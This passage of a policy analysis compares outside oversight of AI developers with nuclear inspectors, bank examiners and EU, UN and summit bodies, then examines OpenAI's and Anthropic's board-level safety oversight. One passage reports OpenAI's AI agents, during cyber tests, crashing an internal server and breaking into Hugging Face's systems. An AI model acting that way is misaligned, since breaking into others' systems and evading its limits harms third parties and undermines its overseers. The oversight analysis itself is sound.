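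At the same meeting, the committee approved its minutes from March. NIH expects institutions to post minutes only once the committee has approved them, so a committee that meets every three months can comply and still publish its decisions three months late, by which time many AI safety decisions would be obsolete.

### Inspectors who work at nuclear plants

Charnock and colleagues note that every US nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Federal rules require the plant's operator to give them an office and, once they have met the site's security and safety requirements, the same access as regular employees. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is on the way unless the inspector asks them to.

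A resident inspector might start the day in the control room, reading the overnight logs and asking operators about anything unusual. She attends planning meetings, walks through the plant, watches maintenance and checks whether staff have fixed problems they reported earlier. She can therefore compare what managers say in meetings with the condition of the equipment. Specialists visit to examine subjects such as radiation protection or fire safety in more depth.

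Resident inspectors do not run the plant. An inspector who sees something dangerous tells the plant's managers and her superiors at the NRC, which can then demand repairs, impose fines or order a shutdown. The agency grades most findings by their importance for safety, from green (very low) through white and yellow to red (high), and publishes most inspection reports.

Inspectors can miss serious problems even with daily access to a plant. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining of stainless steel was still holding back the reactor's high-pressure water. Warning signs had appeared for years, including rust that repeatedly clogged air filters inside the reactor building. The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant throughout, but neither the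 agency nor the operator connected the signs in time.

### Examiners who work in banks

Two main federal agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve, station teams of examiners in the largest US banks. The OCC keeps a continuous presence at banks with assets of over $500 billion, according to Charnock and colleagues. By law, its examiners can investigate all of a national bank's affairs and question the bank's staff under oath.

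Examiners read internal risk reports and committee minutes, meet managers and auditors, and test samples of the bank's loans and calculations. They rate the bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (close to failure) and can tell it to correct weaknesses. Unlike the NRC, bank supervisors keep most of their findings secret, partly because news of a bad rating could cause customers to withdraw their money. Outsiders therefore seldom learn whether examiners are doing their job well.

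After the financial crisis, the public got one look at how bank supervisors worked. In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the New York Fed's supervisors had not done more to prevent the crisis. Beim interviewed staff and described a culture in which people deferred to banks and were afraid to speak up. Supervisors wanted everyone to agree before they acted, which delayed or weakened their conclusions. Several people described regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they are supposed to regulate. One said they saw it set in within their first three weeks on the job.

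The report became public only because a federal commission on the financial crisis released it in 2011. It drew on interviews at one institution soon after the crisis, when staff had reason to blame the culture or each other. But the New York Fed had commissioned the report and had no obvious interest in making itself look captured.

Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in October 2011 and worked as an examiner at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, which the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on in 2014. In one recording, examiners discuss a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander that a senior supervisor considered legal but "shady". After the examiners questioned Goldman about it, one of Segarra's colleagues worried that seeming too critical might discourage the bank from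 telling them about such deals in future.

This fear weakens any arrangement in which inspectors depend on the goodwill of the people they inspect. The New York Fed's examiners had legal powers to demand information, yet they still worried about losing the bank's cooperation. An outsider without such powers at an AI company would have more reason to be tactful.

Segarra also concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change this finding and fired her in May 2012 after she refused. The New York Fed rejected her allegations and said it had fired her for her performance. A court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whether the supervisors were captured. The recordings are one examiner's selection, but they are unusually direct evidence of how supervisors talked when they thought nobody outside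 would hear them.

### Does rotation prevent capture?

Moving inspectors regularly should make it harder for them to become too friendly with the people they inspect. The NRC normally limits a resident inspector to seven years at one site. The remark about three weeks suggests that such a limit is not enough. If newcomers learn deference from their own colleagues, moving them to another bank will not undo it.

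Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 inspections of working conditions at factories that supply global brands. Inspectors reported fewer violations when one of them had inspected the factory before. Familiarity may have made them more lenient, or the factories may have fixed the things those inspectors were most likely to notice.

Banking provides a cleaner comparison because federal and state supervisors take turns examining some banks on a schedule set by law. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal et al., 2014) compared the ratings that both gave to the same banks. Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors. Banks were more likely to fail where state supervisors were especially lenient compared with federal ones. The paper found no evidence that state supervisors were going easy on banks that might later hire them. They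 were more lenient partly because they gave more weight to the local economy and some had fewer resources.

This study is about alternating between agencies, so it does not show what happens when one agency rotates its own staff. But it suggests a useful check for AI. If two organisations took turns assessing the same developer and their findings consistently differed, at least one of them would need to re-examine its methods.

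Rotation also has a drawback, because inspectors need time to learn how a site works. If this takes a year, an inspector who stays for seven years spends about 14% of her time learning, while one who stays for two years spends half. With two inspectors on two-year terms that begin a year apart, the site would always have one new inspector and one who already knows it.

Charnock and colleagues argue that outside assessors should stay at AI companies for long periods. They would learn the company's particular systems, follow repairs until they are finished, and check that the repairs still work after the systems change. They could also start investigating an incident without first negotiating access. In a short trial at Anthropic, METR found a flaw in the company's monitoring that METR called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the infrastructure.

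They accept that long proximity can threaten independence, and suggest that colleagues who do not work at the developer periodically review the assessors' findings. A waiting period before assessors can join the industry may also help. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised. The two measures address different problems, since a waiting period makes an inspector less likely to go easy on a future employer but won't help one who has stopped noticing warning signs, such as air filters full of rust.

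### What could work at AI companies?

AI developers could adopt some of these practices immediately. Others depend on laws, technical rules or equipment that the AI industry doesn't have.

| Practice | What an AI developer could do | What supports it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Public advice before a drug's approval | Publish the test evidence, without dangerous details, and let outside experts vote on release | The FDA can demand evidence and refuse approval |
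| ECHA's observers | Give observers papers, let them speak and brief them after closed sessions | A public agency runs the meetings |
| Outside members of biosafety committees | Appoint outsiders to the internal safety panel and post its minutes | NIH can withdraw research funding |
| Resident inspectors' access | Give assessors the same access as staff, with no advance warning of checks | Federal rules bind the plant's operator |
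| Graded inspection findings | Grade failures to follow the company's own safety framework | Detailed engineering rules and experience of how equipment fails |
| Inspectors' long terms | Let assessors stay for years and have others review their work | Reactors that change little over decades |

A panel's public vote on releasing a model would be useful only if the company could not quietly choose an easier question. The company could commit to calling the panel whenever a model's test results reach a set threshold, and let the panel add its own questions. If the company later wanted to release the model for a different reason or with different safeguards, it would have to return to the panel. The company and any government reviewers should also write separate papers, and dissenting staff should be able to address the panel directly.

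Adding outside members to an internal safety panel would be easier, because they can read confidential material and vote without publishing it. But two outsiders on a large panel can lose every vote. They would be more useful if they could attach a written dissent to the panel's recommendation and send it to the board.

Legal powers matter most when a company no longer wants to cooperate. A nuclear operator cannot dismiss its resident inspectors after a bad report, but an AI developer may be able to dismiss assessors it has invited. A contract can require the developer to give months of notice and public reasons for ending access, but it cannot give assessors the power to stop a release.

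The lack of settled technical standards is harder to fix. A nuclear plant inspector can compare a valve's behaviour with a written limit based on decades of engineering. An assessor at an AI company can check whether staff ran the tests in the safety framework, but experts still disagree about whether those tests would detect the most serious dangers. She therefore also needs to question the rules, and she will often have to report that she doesn't know whether a safeguard is adequate.

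Because AI systems change quickly, a review that ends in March may describe systems that no longer exist in June, which strengthens the argument for continuous access. The pace of change also weakens one of the main arguments for keeping the same inspector for years. Much of what a resident inspector learns about a reactor in her first year will still be true in her seventh, while an AI assessor's knowledge of the systems may go out of date within months. A long-serving assessor would still know whom to ask and which past promises to check, but a newcomer with recent technical skills could sometimes notice more about the systems themselves.

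## What can outsiders see of the public bodies that deal with AI?

Several public bodies now write rules for AI, advise on them or discuss what they should be, and most admit outsiders in some form. A useful test of each body is whether outsiders can see the draft text, the evidence and the reasons while the result can still change. How much the body decides also matters, because a government gives up more by opening a meeting where officials settle what a company must do than by opening a conference that ends in a voluntary declaration.

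### The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, began negotiating a treaty on AI in 2022. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence let civil society groups attend plenary meetings as observers. In January 2023 the committee assigned the text to a drafting group open only to potential parties to the treaty. The news outlet Euractiv reported that month that the United States had asked for this because it did not want to show its negotiating positions to people who did not represent governments. Observers could still attend the plenary and comment there on the text that the drafting group sent back.

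The committee went on to publish several drafts during 2023, so observers could read the wording months before governments adopted the treaty in May 2024. The drafts did not show which government wanted which wording, or why, so campaigners needed leaks or press reports to learn whom to persuade. One of the main disputes, which observers could follow in the drafts, was whether the treaty should bind private companies as well as public authorities. The final text covers public authorities and lets each government choose whether to apply the same obligations to companies or address their risks in another way.

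The American reason has some merit, because negotiators who reveal the least they would accept may be offered nothing better. But the drafts became public anyway, so the closed group mainly hid which governments were behind each proposal. The committee could have addressed much of the groups' complaint by publishing a short explanation with each draft of why the contested passages had changed, without naming any country.

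The treaty offers observers little future access. It creates a Conference of the Parties, where governments will review how the treaty is working, and mentions public hearings "where appropriate". The parties must adopt the conference's rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force, so any one of them could hold up a rule giving observers a firm right to attend.

### Four advisory bodies in the European Union

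The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission the power over general-purpose models, and the Commission exercises it through its AI Office. The office began enforcing the rules in August 2026 and can demand documents and test models. The four bodies around it only advise or hold discussions.

| Body | Members | What it can do | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Board | One representative of each member state | Advise the Commission and member states | Agendas, participants and minutes, after any redactions |
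| Scientific panel | 60 independent experts | Advise the AI Office and alert it to a dangerous model | Members' declarations of interests |
| Advisory Forum | 174 people from companies, universities and civil society | Give opinions when the Board or the Commission asks | An annual report |
| Signatory Taskforce | Companies that signed the code of practice and chose to join | Discuss how to apply the code and comment on guidance | A list of members and high-level summaries of meetings |

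Most observers at the AI Board are themselves public authorities. The current text of the Act on the European Commission's *Article 65* page makes the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, an observer. The Board's rules of procedure (European Artificial Intelligence Board, 2024) add Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The AI Office can admit other countries, organisations or individuals if the Commission and the Board agree. Observers may join the discussion but may not disclose what they learn there.

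A member who wants observers to leave must ask before the meeting adopts its agenda. The Board's chair can then exclude observers from one item or from the whole meeting, and they later receive minutes without the closed items. This is a little better than at the climate talks, where a chair can close a contact group at any time. Neither chair has to give a reason.

The Board can also adopt an opinion without meeting. Members then have at least five working days to vote in writing, and silence counts as agreement. Observers have no discussion to attend unless a majority of members insists on one. American commissioners found the same gap in the Sunshine Act.

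In March 2025 the secretariats of two European Parliament committees asked to become observers on the AI Board. The Parliament had helped write the AI Act, but the Board agreed only to analyse the request further, according to the minutes in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025). At the same meeting, the Board admitted the European Forum for Innovation Facilitators to one of its sub-groups by consensus.

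The minutes do not explain the difference. They record four times that members "asked questions and made comments" and report that several members wanted longer consultation periods, but they give no country's position on anything. When one member brought up the minutes' level of detail, the Board agreed that anyone who wanted a position recorded should say so while speaking. Minutes can sensibly leave out names to protect candour, as the Federal Reserve's did before 1993, but these often leave out the arguments too. The item numbers jump from 4 to 6 and from 7 to 9. The missing items may well be coffee and lunch breaks, but the AI Office can redact minutes before publication, so a reader cannot be sure.

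The minutes also come out late. Minutes dated 23 April list a Board discussion of a draft of the code of practice as upcoming on 3 April. Anyone relying on them would have learned of the discussion almost three weeks too late.

The European Commission lists ten Board meetings up to 18 November 2026 and publishes documents that the Board has endorsed. But outsiders tend to see these documents once they are unlikely to change. In March 2026, for instance, the Board endorsed three reports that were to be published soon afterwards, according to the European Commission (2026). People who want to influence such a report have to go through their own government. For one report on technical standards, each national delegation answered a survey after consulting industry, researchers and, "where appropriate", civil society. Outsiders can also request a draft under the EU's access-to-documents law. The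 *De Capitani* judgment should help them, but the Board can easily finish the draft before the request is decided.

The European Parliament's working group on the AI Act is easier to follow. The Parliament says the group's co-chairs report back to committee in filmed sessions that anyone can watch. Viewers hear only a co-chair's account of the group's meetings, but they hear one several times a year and can see who gives it.

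### Advice and alerts

The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the scientific panel's 60 members on 1 June. Unlike the other three bodies, the panel can send the AI Office a formal warning, called a "qualified alert", if it has reason to suspect that a particular model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert sets out the facts and the panel's reasons. The office may then use its powers to investigate, after informing the AI Board. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer if the panel needs it for its work.

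The panel can send an alert on its own initiative, but only the Commission can demand information from a developer. If the panel's experts notice a worrying pattern in published test results, they cannot check it against the developer's records unless the Commission acts. The Act's article on alerts does not require anyone to tell the public about an alert, so an outsider might never learn that 60 experts had warned about a model and that the Commission had decided to do nothing. Publishing the number of alerts each year, and what the office did about them, would reveal no trade secrets.

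The Advisory Forum is far larger and has less power. The European Commission says it chose the Forum's 174 members from more than 700 applicants. The Act calls for balanced membership, but ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* counts only 36 members, about a fifth, from organisations registered as non-profits. ECNL is a civil society organisation with an interest in the balance, and its count may leave out academics who share its concerns. The Forum's limited legal powers are a more serious problem. Under *Article 67* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, it may prepare opinions "at the request of the Board or the Commission". The article gives it no power to issue one on a subject that neither wants to raise.

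At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, the AI Act Advisory Forum adopted its rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, represents the non-commercial members, and Catarina Santos Nunes, of the Portuguese software company Starkdata, represents the commercial ones. The AI Office briefed members on its enforcement work and on recent AI capabilities and incidents. It then asked them to discuss either AI companions or AI agents in small groups, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

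That account does not give the groups' conclusions. *The Advisory Forum* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that the Forum must publish an annual report, but that is a slow way to tell the public what advice the AI Office received. It would be more useful to publish each opinion when the Forum delivers it, and to publish the Commission's reply before the Commission acts.

Unlike the public, members can question the AI Office in person. The Board can also invite them to observe its sub-groups, where officials prepare much of its work. Observing a sub-group while it drafts a report would give them more influence than attending the Board meeting that endorses it.

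### Who got to shape the code of practice?

The AI Act sets broad duties for general-purpose models, and the voluntary code of practice details how a developer can meet them. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Nearly 1,000 people attended the online plenary that opened the drafting of the code on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Participants joined four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, identifying severe risks, reducing those risks by technical means, and reducing them through company governance. Independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the text. Participants sent written comments on each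 draft and discussed it with the chairs, who then revised it. The Commission published the second draft on 19 December 2024, a little over a month after the first.

Developers could take part in all this and also had their own workshops with the chairs, starting on 23 October 2024. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justified the separate workshops by saying that the code was mainly addressed to developers. That is a fair reason to hear them at length, because rules based on a misunderstanding of how companies train models will not work. But it is a weaker reason to hear them separately, because nobody was there to challenge a developer who called a safeguard impractical. The AI Office promised at the outset to share minutes of the workshops with everyone in the plenary. How much the minutes helped depended on whether they recorded what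 each developer had asked the chairs to change.

The process did well on timing until its last stage. Anyone could read three successive drafts and see what had changed. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) appeared in March and invited a final round of comments through a survey, the working groups and the developers' workshops. The public then saw no new text until the finished code was published on 10 July 2025. During those four months, the public could not compare the chairs' latest wording with what developers were asking for, and late compromises are often the most important ones. The Commission and the AI Board formally confirmed on 1 August that the code was adequate, but outsiders had little chance to influence that decision because the code was already finished.

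The Commission later used much the same method for a code on labelling AI-generated content. The code's second draft drew on written comments from hundreds of participants and observers.

Since early 2026 the companies have also had a forum, the Signatory Taskforce, for discussing what the first code means in practice. Werner (2026), in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, reports that the AI Office chairs it and promised to register its meetings and publish high-level summaries, subject to commercial confidentiality. The Taskforce can comment on guidance, but the AI Office still holds formal public consultations.

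At the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office told companies that how people use a released model can count in assessing its risks, according to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. The office also said that companies could use "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Broadly, such a clause lets a developer argue that its model adds little to the danger that other models already pose. This matters to outsiders because how strictly the office reads the clause could decide whether a company has to hold a model back.

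CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes the meeting as an opportunity for signatories and the AI Office to discuss how to implement the code. The office published its report of the meeting on 3 August, 17 days after the meeting and a day after enforcement began. Because the report is public, researchers can quote the office's interpretation of the code against a company that ignores it. But the companies heard that interpretation first and could dispute it at the meeting. A high-level summary need not reveal whether any of them pressed for a looser standard or whether the office agreed.

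### The UN's panel and its Global Dialogue

The United Nations has separated the people who assess the evidence on AI from the governments that discuss what to do about it. The 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence were selected from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve in a personal capacity and are independent of governments and companies, according to the UN's own account in EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist.

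In a preliminary report published a week before governments met in Geneva in July 2026, the panel warned that current safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities. Everyone, including groups with no seat at the meeting, could read the evidence before governments discussed it, although a week is not long for a small delegation. The panel's independence protects its judgement of the evidence, but the panel cannot fill the gaps in what companies have disclosed, because it reviews existing research and cannot demand a developer's files.

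The Geneva meeting was the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part, including academics and representatives of companies and civil society groups, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Others could follow it online. Organisations and individuals had sent more than 1,500 written submissions since January, and the UN compared the priorities of the different groups. Only governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

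The UN also posted governments' statements under their own names, so in this respect the Dialogue is more informative than the AI Board's minutes or the Council of Europe's drafts. EJIL: Talk! could therefore compare the statements, and found no mention of human rights in those of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred to human rights law. Campaigners can use such a comparison before the Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027.

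Being this open carried little risk for governments, partly because the Dialogue cannot bind them. Nobody in Geneva was deciding whether a company could release a model. The record is a good guide to the positions that governments are happy to defend in public, but the prepared statements don't show what any government would concede in a negotiation.

### Summits, the G20 and the safety institutes

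The AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, have no permanent rules on access. Each host decides whom to invite and what they may do. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes how civil society's access has expanded unevenly. Few civil society groups attended the Bletchley summit. The hosts in Paris gave them places on a steering committee and in working groups but restricted access to the main summit. The hosts in New Delhi put their sessions on the official programme and let the public in, but excluded civil society on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives.

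Hickok and colleagues argue that civil society groups have gained chances to speak at the summits but little say over the agenda or the final declaration. They held a side event in New Delhi, so they know the arrangements at first hand and also want a larger role. Their complaint about follow-up is easier to check. More than 90 countries signed the New Delhi declaration, but the summits have no procedure for tracking whether anyone carries out the promises made at them, so even an outsider who attended every session would have no official record of which promises were kept.

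When access depends on the host, a new host can also take it away. The G20, a group of large economies, rotates its presidency every year, and in 2026 the United States, as host, dropped the civil society track. Groups from many countries had used the track to send governments joint recommendations before the leaders' summit, and they had no standing right to have it restored. The track had never let them watch leaders negotiate, so they mainly lost a way to advise governments and contact officials.

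The national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, formed an international network in November 2024. It has mainly published joint statements and reports on joint testing exercises. In one 2025 exercise, the institutes tested whether AI agents leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or could carry out cyberattacks. The reports describe how the institutes ran the tests and where the methods caused trouble, so other researchers can criticise the methods before the next round. They include much less about the institutes' discussions, such as whether one institute objected to a method or wanted to publish a result that another preferred to hold back. The network does not decide whether a company may release a model, but an institute's view of what counts as a good test may influence a government that does.

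Some of the most consequential American discussions are among the hardest to observe. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that executives and officials are settling AI policy in private meetings. On 3 December 2026, members of the Trump administration's AI task force met companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House in September. The public knows of the meeting through a White House statement, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The statement omits what the companies resisted and what the officials gave up. It does give dates, including a deadline of 31 December for each company's promise to hire an external auditor, so outsiders can at least check whether the companies keep that promise.

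## Can outsiders see the safety decisions of company boards and committees?

Company boards normally meet in private, and the public has no general right to read their minutes. But a board can agree to admit an observer, usually someone an investor sends to monitor its investment. OpenAI has adapted this arrangement for safety oversight, while Anthropic lets an independent trust choose some of its directors. People in these roles can learn far more than the public, but little of what they learn is disclosed.

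### What may a board observer see?

A board observer's rights come from a contract. Under the model contract that American venture capital investors commonly use, the company invites the observer to every board meeting and sends her the same notices, papers and minutes as the directors. She must keep them confidential. The company can withhold papers or ask her to leave if her access could reveal trade secrets, create a conflict of interest or endanger legal privilege, or if she or the investor she represents is a competitor.

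Legal privilege lets a company keep its lawyers' confidential advice out of court. If the company shares that advice with an outsider, a court may decide that it has given up the protection. Directors can normally hear the advice without this risk because they act for the company, but an observer may not count as part of the company. If a company's AI models had just broken into another company's computer systems, its board would almost certainly want legal advice, and an observer might have to leave during an important safety discussion.

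An observer might have a conflict of interest if her employer was negotiating to buy the company's products. Directors have conflicts too, but they owe the company a duty of loyalty. An observer usually owes no such duty and may be there to serve whoever sent her.

### Microsoft's seat at OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. OpenAI then gave Microsoft an observer seat on its new board. The seat made another surprise less likely, but it was a poor substitute for public oversight because Microsoft sold OpenAI's models to its own customers and so had a commercial interest in their release.

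Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. It told OpenAI that the new board had made significant progress and that an observer was no longer necessary. Microsoft had another reason to leave, which it did not mention: competition authorities in the United States, the European Union and Britain had been examining its influence over OpenAI. OpenAI said it would have no more board observers and would instead hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors.

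Microsoft still had an observer seat on OpenAI's board when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Microsoft published no account of what its observer heard about the release, so the seat doesn't help outsiders reconstruct the decision.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has two boards, one for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one for OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that develops and sells the models. The Foundation controls the company. OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose it in return for commitments. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board.

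In 2024, Peters reported for The Verge that, according to OpenAI, the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee can also halt a release even if it falls within the company's risk thresholds. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. On safety and security matters, the for-profit company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same commitments.

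The memorandum also promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety actions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires no such approval. But outsiders cannot tell which actions need approval. These should be listed in a contract between the Foundation and the company, and in a 2024 board resolution on the committee's authority. OpenAI had published neither by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring.

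Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He sits on the Foundation's board and attends the for-profit company's board as an observer, not a member. He may attend all meetings of that board and its committees, and he receives everything the directors regularly get, plus any additional information they get about AI safety and security. These rights are stronger than an investor's observer would usually have, because the memorandum includes no exceptions for legal privilege or conflicts of interest, though another agreement might.

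The advantage of making the chair an observer is that he can follow the company's business without sharing responsibility for its profits. But he is only partly an outsider, because he is a director of the organisation that controls the company. The memorandum also gives him no right to tell the public what he hears.

An observer also cannot learn about a problem at a board meeting if nobody tells the board. Before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, staff had linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a test on 27 June. They advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. Not For Private Gain assembled this sequence from material OpenAI released after the attack, but could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. An observer could have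 attended every board meeting that summer without hearing about the safety decision to let the tests continue.

On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board and the committee. He also became a non-voting observer on the for-profit board. The memorandum specifies only the chair's observation rights, and the Foundation's announcement does not say whether Christiano's are the same. Christiano advises CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, where he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

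The memorandum gave the Foundation a year to find a second director who did not also sit on the for-profit board. Christiano was appointed about six weeks before that deadline, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the restructuring's first year. The Foundation's other nine directors sit on both boards, so everyone on the committee except Kolter and Christiano also helps govern the business that the committee oversees. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time, had any dedicated staff.

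The committee has used its powers at least twice. Fortune (2025) reports that in November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever held up a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Six months later he had to testify in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the committee had formally requested two delays, and that its questions had delayed other models. He added that nobody had pushed back.

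This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever management proposes. But the public doesn't know why the committee intervened or what the intervention achieved. A two-day delay to correct a report would be very different from a two-month delay to fix a dangerous model.

Outsiders can partly reconstruct OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 because they know the dates, the safeguards and the risk classification. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra reached the Critical level because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that the committee had the final say on releasing models such as Astra. Outsiders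 don't know what the committee asked, whether it imposed conditions or whether anyone disagreed.

Outsiders can reconstruct about as much of that summer's two-week training pause. OpenAI said it used the time to better isolate and monitor its training systems and to strengthen alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended. It did not say who ordered the pause or approved the restart.

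Christiano, the new observer, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wanted the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The standard is sensible, but his own committee publishes too little for outsiders to apply it to the committee's decisions.

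### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gives outsiders a role in choosing its board members through its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust has five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the arrangements are designed to keep trustees free of any financial interest in the company. Anthropic says that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with it, and that the Trust also advises the company's board and leaders.

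The Trust's power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes Anthropic's original plan for that number to grow over time. By October 2026 the Trust controlled four of the board's seven seats, but one of those four was vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post by the pseudonymous writer loops, reports that the chief executive could break ties. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would therefore have had the deciding vote if the Trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three.

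Anthropic disclosed new arrangements that month in the filing for its stock market listing. It has since raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Under these arrangements, the Trust elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to rely on the directors it had chosen.

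The Trust's majority on Anthropic's board may depend on the founders. The Trust elects three directors by itself and nominates a seventh, who could break ties, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. But the board's nominating committee must consent to the seventh director's appointment or removal, and the founders are expected to control that committee. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, will be on it, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

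*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that stockholders could apparently override the Trust and that Anthropic had not published the details. Mowshowitz (2026) later concluded from the company's filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. The filing answered some questions about who could overrule the trustees, but only after the Trust had existed for three years. The agreement that governs the Trust was still not public in early October 2026, according to loops.

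The trustees have been entitled to better information than the public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's safety framework of May 2025. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether to release a model. Before the release, the Trust received their decision, the report on the model's safeguards, and any comments from staff or outside experts. It could therefore object in time, but the framework gave it no veto. Anthropic replaced that framework in February 2026, so the trustees may now receive different information.

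Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust had elected both.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it gave the model stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It published its reasons and described the protections, so outsiders can reconstruct much of management's argument. But it did not publish any response from the trustees, so outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees questioned the decision or only received the papers.

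### How twelve safety frameworks compare

Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (the highest possible standard). One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency. The team then weighted the criteria by importance.

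The median governance score was 20%, and the highest was Anthropic's 49%. A company that copied the best governance practice from each of the twelve frameworks would have scored 75%. The table gives the results for the best-known developers.

| Developer | Governance overall | Board risk committee | Internal audit | Independent challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
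| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% or less | 50% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 15% | 10% or less | 0% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% or less |

OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored highest on having a board committee that oversees risk. Nine of the twelve developers scored 10% or less, although the voluntary accord that several companies signed at the White House in September 2026 includes such a committee. Anthropic scored 75% on a separate criterion, oversight by a body outside the board, because of its Trust. Ten developers scored zero on that criterion.

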